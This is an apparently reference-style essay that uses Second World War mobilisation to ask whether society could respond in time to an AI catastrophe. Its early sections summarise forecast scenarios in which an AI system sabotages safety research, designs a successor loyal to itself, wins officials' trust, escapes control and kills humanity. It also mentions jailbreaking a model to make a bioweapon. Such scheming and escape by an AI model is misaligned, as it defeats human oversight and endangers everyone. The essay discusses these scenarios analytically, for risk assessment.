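# Wartime mobilisation as a guide to how society would respond to an AI catastrophe

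## What is being compared with what?

Wartime mobilisation means redirecting a country's labour, industry, money and law to a war effort. The standard example is the Second World War, when the United States and many other countries converted their civilian economies to war production. The war is now a common comparison in debates about artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers believe AI could cause harm on a national or global scale, and people who ask whether humanity would act in time to prevent it look for earlier cases in which whole societies changed course quickly.

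Writers on AI draw two very different lessons from the Second World War. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that machines far smarter than people would kill everyone, and that governments must ban their development worldwide. According to *Book Review*, an online essay about the book, one of their reasons for hope is that humanity won the war, and so has shown that it can do hard and expensive things. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a detailed forecast in the form of a story, cites the same war to show how quickly factories can change what they make. In the story, AI systems direct a faster version of this process, and humanity eventually dies. Both lessons could be sound, because they rest on different aspects of the war.

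### Mobilisation, conversion and catastrophe

Industrial conversion is narrower than mobilisation and means changing existing factories from one product to another, as when car plants made aircraft parts and tanks. A government can mobilise with little conversion, by drafting soldiers, raising taxes and building new arms plants on empty land. It can also convert a few factories without asking much of the population. Some arguments about AI are based on the whole of wartime mobilisation, including public resolve, while others are based only on the conversion of factories.

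An AI-driven catastrophe is harm on a national or global scale that AI causes, either because people misuse it or because they lose control of it. Yudkowsky and Soares's *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on their book's website, gives an example of misuse in which a terrorist uses AI to create a biological weapon and kills a large part of the population. The terrorist may first have to "jailbreak" the model (trick it into ignoring its safety rules). In this case, a person chooses the goal and relies on the AI's skill to achieve it. Once the attack has happened, the emergency is obvious, and governments know to look for a culprit and a pathogen.

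Loss of control looks quite different. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, a fictional American company trains a system named Agent-4, which does AI research better than any human. Its training rewards success at difficult tasks much more reliably than honesty, so it ends up with goals other than those the company wrote down. Researchers find signs that it is sabotaging their safety work. A committee of company and government representatives votes six to four to keep using it, since the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is two months behind. Agent-4 then designs a successor that serves Agent-4's interests, and the successor wins officials' trust by giving them excellent advice. By 2030 a later system controls enough robots and factories to do without people, and it kills them with biological weapons. In a second ending, the company slows down and humans stay in charge. At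 the time of publication, Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year for such systems, but thought they could well arrive earlier or later.

For most of that story, nothing looks like an attack. The economy booms, new medicines arrive every week, and the people who warned of disaster are ridiculed. People who would rally at once after a terrorist caused an epidemic might see no reason to do so here. Measures against one of these dangers may also not help with the other. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that after an AI-assisted epidemic, AI companies would argue for building more capable models to defend against the next one.

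An incident of that sort could nevertheless serve as a warning shot, one serious enough to reveal a danger but not so serious that it prevents a response. Many people who worry about AI put their hopes in one. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, describes the hope that a single event will force people to confront the path they are on and give them the clarity to leave it. The essay then questions that hope.

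### Three predictions from one war

The most hopeful prediction is that people would mobilise against AI. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine everyone waking up one morning believing a quarter of what they believe, and knowing that everyone else believes it too. In the passage that *Book Review* quotes, people, including soldiers, police officers and parents, then walk into the street and shut down the datacenters. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same argument about heads of government in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on their website. Leaders who expected AI to kill them and their children would keep a treaty against it and help to enforce it, by military force if necessary.

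This prediction is conditional on people believing in the danger, and Yudkowsky and Soares leave open whether world leaders will. Schubert (2016) makes a more general case for optimism in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*. He argues that forecasters often underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster, an error he calls sleepwalk bias. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it, and forecasters also confuse predictions of what will happen with warnings of what will happen if nobody acts. He sees this bias as one reason to be somewhat less pessimistic, but he does not claim that people always recognise a danger and act on it.

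A second group of writers expects race mobilisation, a national effort to build more powerful AI before a rival does rather than to prevent harm from AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted something close to it in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected frightening demonstrations, such as a model that helps novices make biological weapons or one that hacks critical systems by itself, to persuade officials that AI would be a decisive military technology. He thought the mood in Washington would change around 2026 or 2027. The trigger is much the same as in the hopeful prediction, a shock that convinces people AI is extremely powerful, but here they conclude that their own country must have it.

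*AI 2027* shows what such an effort might involve. The White House draws up a plan to use the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. The government would take datacenters from companies that have fallen behind and give them to the leading company, raising its share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. The Chinese government merges the research of its AI companies and sends more than 80% of new chips to a single site. The word mobilisation fits even though nobody is fighting yet, because law, industry and money all serve one goal.

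The remaining prediction is that AI systems could convert industry for their own ends. Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described how this could work in his interview with Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. American industry converted to military production over several years in the Second World War, without superhuman intelligence to manage each step. Shulman argued that advanced AI could supply that management and turn car plants over to making robots, while human workers followed spoken instructions from their phones until there were enough robots to replace them. He was describing what would be physically possible, whoever was in charge. The conversion would be a catastrophe if the systems giving the instructions had escaped human control.

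All three predictions could come true together. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese governments open special zones for AI-directed factories because each fears the other's weapons, so race mobilisation provides the industry that the AI systems later use for themselves. But different evidence from the war is relevant to each prediction. The conversion of a car plant in the 1940s bears directly on how fast machines could retool a factory, but not on whether the public would recognise a danger in software that most people find useful. The relevant evidence for that is what people believed before the war and how long they took to act on it.

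### Response time and warning time

A country can change its economy with astonishing speed and still be too late. To tell whether a response would come in time, it helps to split it into stages and compare their total length with the time available:

recognition delay + decision delay + conversion time < warning time

Recognition delay is the time from the first good evidence of a danger until those who can act accept that the danger is real. Decision delay runs from that acceptance until they commit law, money and authority. Conversion time runs from that commitment until there are results on the scale needed. Those results may be tanks or vaccines, but for AI they could also be trained inspectors and working monitors in every large datacenter. Warning time runs from the first good evidence to the point after which a response no longer helps.

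In an invented case, researchers publish good evidence that a new type of AI model can copy itself onto outside computers and resist removal. The warning time is 36 months, after which such models will have spread too widely for any government to remove them. Company heads and officials dispute the finding for 12 months before they accept it. Passing a law and setting up an agency takes another 8 months. The agency then needs 20 months to hire inspectors and bring the datacenters under control. The response takes 40 months in total, which is 4 months too long.

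Halving the conversion time to 10 months would cut the total to 30 months, and the response would succeed. Halving the recognition delay would also work, giving a total of 34 months. But if the warning time were only 12 months, the argument over the evidence would use up all of it, and however well industry was organised afterwards, it could not make up the lost time. Wartime output figures therefore cannot settle the question alone, because they measure what happened after governments had committed themselves.

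The quantities also affect one another. A warning shot can shorten the recognition delay, but it does not extend the warning time. If it came in month 30 of the invented case, six months would remain for everything else. Preparation shortens the conversion time, since an agency that has written its rules and trained its staff before the law passes has less to do afterwards. A partial measure, such as a temporary halt to training larger models, could lengthen the warning time and so allow a slower response. Race mobilisation would probably shorten the warning time by bringing dangerous systems sooner.

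Schubert lists the circumstances in which people are most likely to sleepwalk, and his list fits the inequality well. A catastrophe that arrives fast leaves little warning time. One that is uncertain or hard to observe lengthens the recognition delay, and Schubert tentatively puts artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human mental abilities) here. Decisions come late when voters have more pressing concerns, when states are in conflict, or when each state hopes that others will bear the burden. Conversion takes longer if the problem proves technically harder than it first seemed.

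These stages are harder to date than to define, and the start of the warning period is the hardest to date. In *AI 2027*, researchers catch Agent-4 in September 2027, and December is probably the last month in which humans have any plausible chance of keeping control, which gives about three months of warning. But in January of that year, the company's safety team found that an earlier model might be able to escape and survive on its own. Counting from that discovery gives about eleven months. People who accept the same events will therefore disagree about how much warning there was if they disagree about what counts as good evidence.

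A response has to come in time, but it also has to be the right one. Leicht's *Against Wake-Up Calls* gives the example of the Maginot Line, a belt of fortifications along France's border with Germany. France saw the German threat and finished the line in 1938, but in 1940 German motorised forces went around it.

### One case or many

Leicht uses the Maginot Line as an analogy. An analogy compares a new case with one earlier case, and its strength depends on how alike the two are in the respects that matter. A critic can answer it by pointing to a difference, for instance that France knew who its enemy was. A reference class is a set of past cases that people treat as similar enough to a new one to predict its course, and the prediction is based on how often an outcome occurred in that set. If experts had given 20 serious warnings of disaster in the past century, and societies had responded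 in time to 15 of them, a forecaster could start from a 75% chance of a timely response to the next one and adjust for whatever is special about it. The Second World War would count as only one case, however well people remember it.

Sleepwalk bias is a claim about how often people act compared with how often forecasters expect them to. Schubert supports it with a few examples, including Marx's prediction of revolution and the Y2K computer bug. Readers who commented on his essay offered the outbreak of the First World War, the *Titanic* and the financial crisis of 2008 as counterexamples. One of them said the question needed a representative sample of past warnings and their outcomes, which would be hard to assemble. Somebody would have to decide whether to sample from wars that a country saw coming, new technologies that alarmed experts, or every large disaster that anyone predicted, and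 there is no reason to expect the same success rate in all of them.

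## How long did countries take to start mobilising for the Second World War?

The Second World War may be a single case in a reference class, but Britain, France and the United States each had to decide whether to respond to the same danger. All three watched Germany rearm in the 1930s, and they acted at different times. Popular accounts of American mobilisation often begin with Japan's attack on the US naval base at Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, which leaves out the recognition delay and the decision delay. By then Adolf Hitler had ruled Germany for almost nine years, and Britain had been at war with Germany for more than two.

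January 1933, when Hitler took power, is a convenient starting date for all three countries, but an early one, since nobody could then be sure that he would start a war. One could argue for starting instead in March 1935, when Germany repudiated the Treaty of Versailles, which had limited its armed forces since the First World War. That would make the totals about two years shorter.

### Britain's partial decisions

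Britain began mobilising from a low base. From 1928 until March 1932, the armed services budgeted on the assumption that no major war would break out for ten years, a period that restarted each day. *Introductory*, the opening chapter of the official history of British war production, describes the results. Only one of the four great private arms firms of 1913 was still fully in the business by 1934, and as late as 1937 the army used wooden dummies in place of its heavier tanks on manoeuvres.

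Officials were already discussing Germany as a potential enemy by the middle of 1933, according to *Early Replacement, 1934-1938*, the next chapter of the same history. In the autumn of 1934 the Cabinet decided to make up the armed services' shortages over five years, but it had already cut the proposed budget by a third. In 1935 two ministers returned from the Continent convinced that Hitler was serious, and the government's immediate financial response was to give the air force an extra £1 million.

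Scheme F, which the Cabinet approved in February 1936, was the first programme designed for fighting rather than for display. It provided for more than 8,000 new aircraft over three years. Two years later the air force had received 4,500, and about 3,000 of those came from orders under earlier programmes.

Economic doctrine accounts for much of the delay. British ministers believed that rearmament must not disturb ordinary trade, even though many workers were unemployed. The Treasury regarded money as a military resource, because Britain could not match Germany in a short war and would have to outlast it in a long one. Spending too much beforehand could weaken the country when it most needed to borrow and import. The Cabinet dropped the rule against disturbing trade on 22 March 1938, soon after Germany annexed Austria.

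Some of the delay was better justified. Fast all-metal monoplanes were still in development in 1934 and 1935, and a much larger order in 1934 would have filled squadrons mostly with aircraft that would soon be obsolete, which the Air Staff wanted to avoid.

In September 1938, at Munich, Britain and France agreed to let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia. *From Peace to War, October 1938 to June 1940*, the third chapter of the official history, lists what the British services lacked then. They had 44 of the 352 modern heavy anti-aircraft guns they planned to have, and one of their 30 fighter squadrons flew Spitfires. By then Britain recognised the danger, and the Air Staff, if anything, overrated it. In August 1938 it put Germany's front-line strength at 3,200 aircraft, when the true figure was 2,847.

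The British government made decisions faster after German troops occupied Prague in March 1939. It promised to prepare an army of 32 divisions, introduced conscription in May and opened a Ministry of Supply on 1 August, five weeks before the war. Still, more than a million British men were unemployed when the war began. The declaration of war on 3 September changed the pace of arms production less than Munich had, or than the Dunkirk evacuation would in early summer 1940. The Cabinet was planning for a three-year war and thought that time favoured Britain. The government did not take the power to direct workers into war jobs until after the German breakthrough in France.

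### Spending as a share of national income

Britain had moved fast by peacetime standards. Engelsberg Ideas' *The fourth arm of defence* puts spending on the services at 2.8% of national income in 1934–35 and 7.7% in 1938–39, and calls the increase the largest in British peacetime history. Germany's effort was far larger. Mark Harrison (1988), an economic historian at the University of Warwick, produced comparable figures for the main powers in *Resource mobilization for World War II*. The figures below, taken from his paper, show the military resources each country used as a share of its national income. They include supplies from abroad, and the American figures exclude what the United States sent to its allies.

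| Year | United States | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1938 | no figure | 7% | 17% |
| 1939 | 1% | 16% | 25% |
| 1940 | 1% | 48% | 44% |
| 1941 | 13% | 55% | 56% |
| 1942 | 36% | 54% | 69% |
| 1943 | 47% | 57% | 76% |
| 1944 | 47% | 56% | no figure |

Britain tripled its share between 1939 and 1940 and briefly overtook Germany. The American share rose steeply in 1941 and again in 1942. The 1941 figure almost entirely reflects peacetime, because the attack on Pearl Harbor came with three weeks of the year left.

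Recognition and decision delay do not apply to Germany, because its government was preparing to start the war. Between 1935 and 1939 it bought as many munitions as the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union combined. Harrison argues that to deter Germany, or to be sure of denying it victory at a reasonable cost, its opponents would have had to rearm in peacetime on a much larger scale than it did. Only the Soviet Union came close to this, spending about 20% of its national income on defence in 1940.

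### French aircraft orders

France recognised early that Germany was dangerous. It had started building the Maginot Line before Hitler took power, and in September 1936 its government approved a four-year arms programme. But French factories could not supply enough modern fighters, so the air ministry turned to the United States for more.

A 1938 telegram in the U.S. State Department's published records gives a sense of the pace. A French senator told the American embassy that the air minister had decided to order P-36 fighters from Curtiss-Wright. But the minister wanted a well-known French pilot to fly one first, to protect himself from later criticism. The senator believed that only three P-36s in the world were fit to fly. In May, the New Zealand Herald's *Aircraft for France* (1938) reported that France had bought 100 American fighters.

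According to History of War's *Curtiss Hawk 75A-C1 (France)*, France's first order of 100 Hawk 75 aircraft began arriving in December 1938, and a second order of 100 began arriving in May 1939. France then ordered another 135, of which 60 reached the country before its defeat in June 1940. Some of the others went to French Morocco, and 20 went to the British air force.

France waited about seven months for the first deliveries of an existing aircraft, and ran out of time on the third order. More fighters might not have saved the country. Harrison attributes Germany's early victories only partly to its economy, and credits much of its success to surprise and well-coordinated attacks.

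### The United States before Pearl Harbor

Starting in 1935, the US Congress passed neutrality acts that banned arms sales to countries at war. According to HistoryNet, many members of Congress were firmly opposed to any part in foreign wars when French buyers approached the treasury secretary, Henry Morgenthau, in 1938. Congress lifted the arms ban in November 1939, on condition that buyers paid cash and carried the goods in their own ships.

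On 16 May 1940, six days after Germany attacked France and the Low Countries, President Franklin Roosevelt asked for the capacity to build 50,000 military aircraft a year. American factories produced 3,611 aircraft in all of 1940, according to Isegoria's *Similar to the dark months after Pearl Harbor* (2020), a blog post that reprints parts of a Vox article. Congress introduced conscription in September 1940. In March 1941 it passed the Lend-Lease Act, which let the president supply Britain and other countries without immediate payment. By September 1941 the US Navy had orders to fire on German submarines on sight in waters under American protection.

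American opinion polls from these years give very different impressions depending on the question. In the first week of September 1939, Gallup asked, "Should we send our Army and Navy abroad to fight against Germany?" Only 16% said yes. Yet 58% were willing to sell aircraft and other war materials to Britain and France, and 58% expected Germany to attack the United States sooner or later if it won in Europe. A majority saw a danger to their own country but still rejected sending forces to fight. Their resistance did not weaken after war broke out, and in December 96.5% opposed going to war with Germany and sending forces abroad, according to the Greymouth Evening Star's *Opposed to War* (1939).

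The fall of France changed Americans' answers to some poll questions but not others. Teaching American History's *Gallup Polls January 1940-January 1941* gives results from the weeks of the German advance. Only 7% of respondents wanted to declare war and send troops, but 90% wanted larger armed forces and 76% said they would pay a special tax for them. Respondents were evenly split on whether every able-bodied man of 20 should serve for a year.

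In *Stay Out of Europe's 'Shooting War' but Help Great Britain, Voters Say*, Gallup (1941) reported surveys that asked which was more important for the United States: keeping out of the war, or trying "to help England win, even at the risk of getting into the war". The share who chose helping England rose from 36% in May 1940 to 52% in September, 60% in December and 68% in January 1941, then stayed level into the spring. The share who thought the United States had been wrong to enter the First World War fell from 64% in April 1937 to 39% in December 1940.

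In January 1941, only 12% of Americans told Gallup they would vote "to go into the war" rather than "to stay out". Teaching American History's *Gallup Polls April – October 1941* gives a figure of 19% for late April. That same month, 68% said they would favour war if it were certain that nothing else could defeat Germany and Italy.

The historian Eric Rauchway (2025) argues in *Historians and the isolationists* that scholars who rely on the voting question exaggerate public opposition. He cites a November 1941 poll in which 70% were willing to enter the war if the country's leaders and military advisers said that it was the only way to defeat Germany. The poll does show that the public was not simply opposed. But it is easy to say yes to a hypothetical war, and Roosevelt had not yet tested that support by asking Congress to declare a real one. The polls are better evidence that Americans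 accepted rearmament and aid to Britain well before the attack on Pearl Harbor than that they would have gone to war without it.

### Nineteen months in 1917 and 1918

In the First World War, by contrast, the United States did most of its industrial preparation after declaring war on 6 April 1917. The fighting ended 19 months later, on 11 November 1918, and much of the equipment it had planned never reached the front. American troops in France fought mainly with French and British artillery, aircraft and tanks. The US Army ordered more than 4,000 light tanks of a French design from American factories, but none arrived in time to fight.

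Poor organisation lengthened the delay. The article on Isegoria describes branches of the armed forces, and even departments within the army, bidding against one another for the same supplies, which raised prices and slowed production. But even with better purchasing, it would still have taken time to choose a design, equip a factory, train its workers and ship the product across the Atlantic.

Rifles were the exception, because American firms had been making them for the British army since before the United States entered the First World War. The firms adapted the British design to American ammunition, and most American soldiers in France carried the adapted rifle. Foreign orders had, in effect, paid for the time needed to set up production. French and British orders later helped American aircraft factories in a similar way.

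Almost exactly 19 months passed between Roosevelt's call for 50,000 aircraft and Pearl Harbor, as long as the United States had spent in the First World War. It had fought that war with borrowed weapons. This time it had 19 months of peace in which to place orders and build plants, then more than three and a half years of war in which to use what they produced. Histories that begin in December 1941 leave out those months of peace, which is partly why the conversion of American industry looks so fast in them.

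### Did it take a shock?

Those who think a shock was necessary can point to the jump in the American spending share from 13% to 36% in a year. Contracts rose even more sharply, from $20 billion of defence contracts in all of 1941 to more than $100 billion of military contracts in the first half of 1942, according to the article on Isegoria. Britain's share tripled in the year of Dunkirk. Both governments had received warnings for years beforehand and had done much less in response.

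The case for preparation depends on what made those jumps possible. Harrison reproduces wartime estimates by the economist Raymond Goldsmith, in which American munitions output in 1940 was five times the annual average of the late 1930s. Output tripled in 1941 and rose just over fourfold in 1942, so proportional growth was about as fast before the attack as after it. Dominic Cummings, a former adviser to the British prime minister, draws a similar lesson from Arthur Herman's book *Freedom's Forge*. In his notes on it, *People, ideas, machines X* (2025), he traces the momentum of 1942 to changes that industry had made in 1940 and 1941.

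Both causes contributed to the surge in British aircraft production in the summer of 1940. Harrison reports that the factories, programmes and aircraft types already in place, along with the shock of defeat in France and the threat of invasion, may have mattered more than Lord Beaverbrook, who became minister of aircraft production that May and is popularly credited with the surge. The shock made people work at a pace they would not have accepted a year earlier, but they also relied on designs that were already finished, such as the Spitfire's.

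Shocks mainly shortened the decision delay, and preparation shortened the conversion time. This leaves open whether governments would have prepared without any shocks. Most of Britain's large steps followed a shock: Austria in 1938, then Munich, then Prague. The best counterexample is Scheme F, which the Cabinet approved in February 1936, a month before German troops marched into the Rhineland. It gave the aircraft industry the shape it kept for the next six or seven years. Governments could therefore make modest early preparations in response to warnings, and these proved valuable, but none of the three democracies committed itself fully on warnings alone.

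The decisive shock could happen abroad. The United States began to rearm in earnest because of France's defeat, which was a warning to Americans but came too late for France itself to act on.

### Estimated delays

The estimates below count from January 1933. The recognition period ends with the Cabinet decision of autumn 1934 for Britain, and with Roosevelt's call of May 1940 for the United States. One decision delay runs from recognition to the first large commitment, and the other runs from recognition to nearly full commitment.

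| Country | Recognition delay | Decision delay: first large commitment | Decision delay: full commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1¾ years | 1¼ years (Scheme F, February 1936) | 5½ years (May 1940) |
| France | close to none | 3½ years (arms programme, September 1936) | 6½ years (outbreak of war, September 1939) |
| United States | 7¼ years | 4 months (conscription, September 1940) | 19 months (Pearl Harbor, December 1941) |

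The American recognition delay is the least certain of these figures. Many Americans in 1933 would have denied that a German government could threaten them, and if the count starts with the outbreak of war in September 1939, the delay falls to eight months. Counting from the common starting date, the United States took almost nine years to reach full commitment, Britain a little over seven and France about six and a half. France reached it first but was the only one of the three to be conquered, because its warning time ran out in June 1940. Britain had more time because of the Channel, and the United States had more time because of an ocean and the other countries already fighting on the far side of it.

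## How fast did their economies change once they had decided?

In 1940, President Roosevelt called for 50,000 military aircraft a year. American factories delivered about 6,000 that year and 96,318 in 1944. Almost three quarters of that increase came in 1942 and 1943. Before then, much of the effort went into contracts, buildings, machine tools and training, which do not appear in output figures.

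### From contract to volume

The first delay was over money. In the 100 days after Roosevelt's call, the armed services ordered only 343 aircraft. Manufacturers hesitated to build huge factories that might stand empty within a few years. The law capped their profits on military contracts and made them spread tax deductions for the cost of a new plant over 20 years. Congress debated these rules all summer before it suspended the cap and shortened the period to five years. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, thought a capitalist country had no alternative. "You've got to let business make money out of the process," he wrote (cited in Gropman 1996, *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*).

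Most aircraft contracts then repaid a firm's audited costs plus a fixed fee, so the government carried the risk. Banks still would not lend enough for the factories, so the government paid for most of them, largely through the Defense Plant Corporation, founded in August 1940, and let manufacturers run them. By the end of the war, the government owned about 90% of the country's aircraft manufacturing capacity. Much the same happened across the economy. *Wartime Socialization of Investment* (Higgs, 2004) reports that from 1942 to 1945 net government investment was $99.4 billion and net private investment was minus $6.2 billion, which means that private firms invested too little to replace what wore out.

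Once the orders arrived, metal ran short. Officials at first gave each order a priority rating, but the services issued so many top ratings that a high rating no longer guaranteed delivery, and firms hoarded whatever they could get. Under the Controlled Materials Plan, which took effect in 1943, officials instead estimated how much steel, copper and aluminium the country would have in the next quarter and divided it among the army, the navy and other agencies. Each agency then divided its share among its contractors.

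The agencies kept fighting over resources until May 1943, when Roosevelt gave James Byrnes, a former senator and Supreme Court justice, authority to settle their disputes. Byrnes began with a staff of ten, while the War Production Board, the main industrial agency, had 20,000. Gropman points out that the government had set up its first mobilisation agency in August 1939, so it took almost four years to find an arrangement that worked.

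Car plants were hard to convert to aircraft production. A car had about 5,000 parts and a B-25 bomber about 165,000, not counting those inside its engines and instruments. When Ford began making aircraft engines at its main car plant, its existing machines could supply only a tenth of the tooling it needed, and it had to have the rest made. Factory layouts also changed constantly. The Saturday Evening Post's *America Overcomes Its Biggest Weakness* (2015) retells the story of a man named Barrett, who left his desk for half an hour, came back to find a tool designer's drafting table in its place, and spent an hour looking for the desk.

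Airframe makers (who built aircraft without their engines) employed 59,000 people in 1940 and 939,000 in 1943. Few of the newcomers had worked on an aircraft, so managers split skilled jobs into simple steps and redesigned the tools. For instance, a counterbalanced rivet gun let one person do a job that had taken two.

Mass production works best when engineers freeze the design, because each change can require new tools and parts. But combat kept revealing faults, and an obsolete fighter was of little use, however cheap it was. As a compromise, factories built a standard aircraft, and separate modification centres then made the latest changes. This was very wasteful. In one case, workers spent 8,000 hours modifying an aircraft that had taken 9,000 hours to build.

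Manufacturers made large savings in labour only once they were producing in volume. Boeing needed more than 140,000 hours of labour to assemble a B-17 bomber in 1941 and fewer than 20,000 in 1944. But most types of aircraft took two to three years from the start of design to the fifth aircraft, and nearly all took more than another year to reach the 500th. If the United States had begun designing a bomber after Pearl Harbor, it would have had its 500th in 1945 at the earliest. Nearly all the aircraft it built in large numbers were in design before June 1940.

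### Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run

The most famous factory of the American war effort stood on farmland that Henry Ford owned at Willow Run, west of Detroit. The Ford Motor Company put up a new building there and brought in its own managers and methods, so this was not strictly industrial conversion. The government had asked the company only for parts of the B-24, a four-engined bomber designed by Consolidated Aircraft. Charles Sorensen, a senior Ford executive, visited Consolidated's plant in San Diego and found workers assembling aircraft outdoors, where the sun warped the parts. Ford offered to build whole bombers instead, and Sorensen promised one an hour.

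The dates and output figures below come from *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, an online exhibit by The Henry Ford museum, except for the date of the first flight, 15 May 1942, which comes from Business Insider.

| Date | Progress | Months since construction began |
|---|---|---|
| March 1941 | Construction begins | 0 |
| September 1941 | Parts production begins | 6 |
| May 1942 | First bomber flies | 14 |
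| December 1942 | 56 bombers built in the whole year | 21 |
| January 1943 | 37 in the month | 22 |
| February 1943 | 70 | 23 |
| March 1943 | 96 | 24 |
| April 1943 | 146 | 25 |
| April 1944 | 453 | 37 |
| September 1944 | Government cuts its order | 42 |

The plant needed almost two years after production started to reach the promised rate. Popular accounts tend to stress how quickly production started. The Saturday Evening Post marvels that it began 15 months after construction did, which is impressive for a factory of that size.

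Design problems caused some of the trouble. Consolidated had drawings for only about 80% of the aircraft, and many of them contradicted one another, so Ford replaced the original 7,500 with more than 20,000 that inexperienced workers could follow. The government also kept changing the design, and Ford had to alter its assembly line each time. The site had no highway or streetcar connection to Detroit, 35 miles away, although the plant would eventually employ more than 42,000 people. A new expressway opened in September 1942, and the government built dormitories for 3,000 workers and homes for 2,500 families. Even so, as many as half the workers quit in the worst months. Critics called the Willow Run plant "Will it Run", and Senator Harry Truman, who led an inquiry into waste in war production, visited twice to find out why it was making so few bombers.

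Ford solved these problems. Consolidated had built a temporary frame around each centre wing section to hold it in place, a method that took 250 hours of labour. Ford built a permanent frame and moved the sections in and out of it by crane, which took one hour. In April 1944 the plant finished a bomber every 63 minutes of working time.

Five months later, when Ford was planning to build 650 a month, the government cut its order sharply. The war's focus was moving to Japan, and the air force wanted the longer-range B-29, which other factories were making. Willow Run still produced almost half of all B-24s, counting 1,893 kits of parts that other plants assembled. Its record is poor only if judged against the belief that a great car company could switch to making bombers within a year.

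### Doubling times

Growth rates are easier to compare when they are expressed as time. If output multiplies by g each year, then after t years it is gᵗ times as large. Setting gᵗ equal to 2 and solving for t gives:

doubling time in years = ln 2 / ln g

American output of military aircraft rose about eightfold between 1940 and 1942, multiplying by about 2.8 each year. At that rate, output doubles in about eight months and grows tenfold in about 2.2 years. Roosevelt's target of 50,000 aircraft a year was a little more than eight times the output of 1940, and the factories reached that pace in the second half of 1942, just over two years after he set it.

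| Year | Military aircraft | g | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | about 2,200 | – | – |
| 1940 | about 6,000 | 2.7 | 8 months |
| 1941 | about 19,400 | 3.2 | 7 months |
| 1942 | 47,836 | 2.5 | 9 months |
| 1943 | 85,898 | 1.8 | 14 months |
| 1944 | 96,318 | 1.1 | 6 years |

The last three totals are from Gropman. Counts for the earlier years vary with what they include. Gropman gives 5,865 for 1939, which probably includes civil aircraft. The article on Isegoria gives 3,611 for 1940, which appears to be a narrower count.

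Growth was fastest when output was small. If aircraft output had kept multiplying by 2.8 each year from 1939, American factories would have built almost 380,000 aircraft in 1944, about four times as many as they did. Tank output grew even faster, from 309 in 1940 to 29,500 in 1943, doubling every five and a half months on average. But it started from almost nothing, as the United States had built only 35 tanks between 1918 and 1933.

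Counting aircraft also understates how much production grew late in the war, because factories were shifting to larger planes. Output of the main four-engined bombers rose from 2,576 in 1942 to 14,884 in 1944. The total weight of airframes produced grew by 47% in 1944, while the number of aircraft grew by only 12%.

Britain's aircraft output rose in a similar pattern, but the rise began and levelled off earlier. Output nearly doubled from about 7,900 in 1939 to 15,000 in 1940, then took three more years to reach 26,000, by which time the country was running out of workers.

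Doubling times don't include the wait for the first unit, which was 14 months at Willow Run. A forecaster who used the formula for a product that nobody yet made would have to add that wait separately.

### Stopping was faster than building

The US government could stop car production much faster than it could start bomber production. On 1 January 1942, less than four weeks after Pearl Harbor, it froze sales of new cars. It then ordered manufacturers to stop making them, and Ford's last civilian car left the line on 10 February. The industry had built more than three million cars in 1941, and it had shut down its main business about nine weeks after the attack.

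Rationing came in more gradually. *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (Field, 2025) reports that the United States had almost no rationing in December 1941, except of machine tools. Tyre rationing began on 5 January 1942, sugar rationing in May and coffee rationing in November. Petrol rationing began in the eastern states in May and in the rest of the country in December. Shoes followed in February 1943 and meat in March. Britain had rationed petrol the month it declared war, and bacon, butter and sugar four months later.

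Rubber is the clearest example of how much faster a government could stop an activity than build an industry. Japan's advance into South-East Asia cut off most of the American supply of natural rubber. The US government restricted tyre sales within days of Pearl Harbor, but the new synthetic rubber industry did not produce enough to replace the lost imports until 1944. A government can stop an activity with an order and some means of enforcing it, but to build an industry it also needs machines, materials and trained people.

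The United States took nine weeks after Pearl Harbor to halt car production, but the government could have ordered the halt at least a year earlier. In December 1940 Walter Reuther, an official of the car workers' union, proposed using spare capacity in car plants to build 500 aircraft a day. The manufacturers rejected the plan, and in 1941 they agreed only to a gradual reduction in car output. Defence wages were giving many Americans enough money to buy a new car for the first time in years, and no company wanted to give up those sales while its rivals continued.

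Halts also differ in how easy they are to enforce. Stopping car production was easy to enforce because a few large companies made nearly all American cars, and nobody could run an assembly line in secret. Petrol rationing was harder because there were millions of buyers and thousands of sellers, and a black market in stolen and forged coupons soon developed. A ban on training larger AI models is also a halt, and its speed would depend on how many organisations could train them and how visible those organisations were. A staff of trained inspectors would take time to build up, as bomber plants did.

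### What made the conversion possible

Gropman rejects the idea that American production was a miracle. Total industrial output rose by 45% between 1941 and 1944, only slightly more than the 38% rise during the peacetime boom from 1921 to 1924. But the scale of factories' shift from civilian goods to weapons was extraordinary.

After the long depression of the 1930s, the United States had room to expand production. About eight million Americans had no job in 1940, and many factories ran well below capacity. Sources disagree about how much of this slack remained by Pearl Harbor. Gropman puts unemployment at five million at the end of 1941, while the economist Ethan Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, describes the economy as close to full employment by then. Part of the gap comes from people on government work-relief schemes, whom only some economists count as unemployed. Employers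 also left some of the available labour unused because of racial discrimination. Roosevelt banned such discrimination in defence industries in 1941, but many firms went on hiring as few African Americans as they could, according to The National WWII Museum's *Becoming the Arsenal of Democracy*.

Foreign orders had given the American aircraft industry a head start. By 1940 Britain and France had ordered more than 6,000 aircraft from American firms and put $72 million into those firms' factories. By one estimate, this brought large-scale production forward by a year.

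Taxes and controls then kept the economy from overheating. The government was paying millions of people to make things they could not buy, while removing many of the goods they wanted, so the extra wages would otherwise have driven up prices. The number of Americans paying income tax rose from about 4 million in 1939 to more than 40 million in 1945, and the government also sold war bonds, froze wages and fixed most prices. Living costs had jumped in the first year of the war, but rose by only 4.8% between April 1943 and September 1945.

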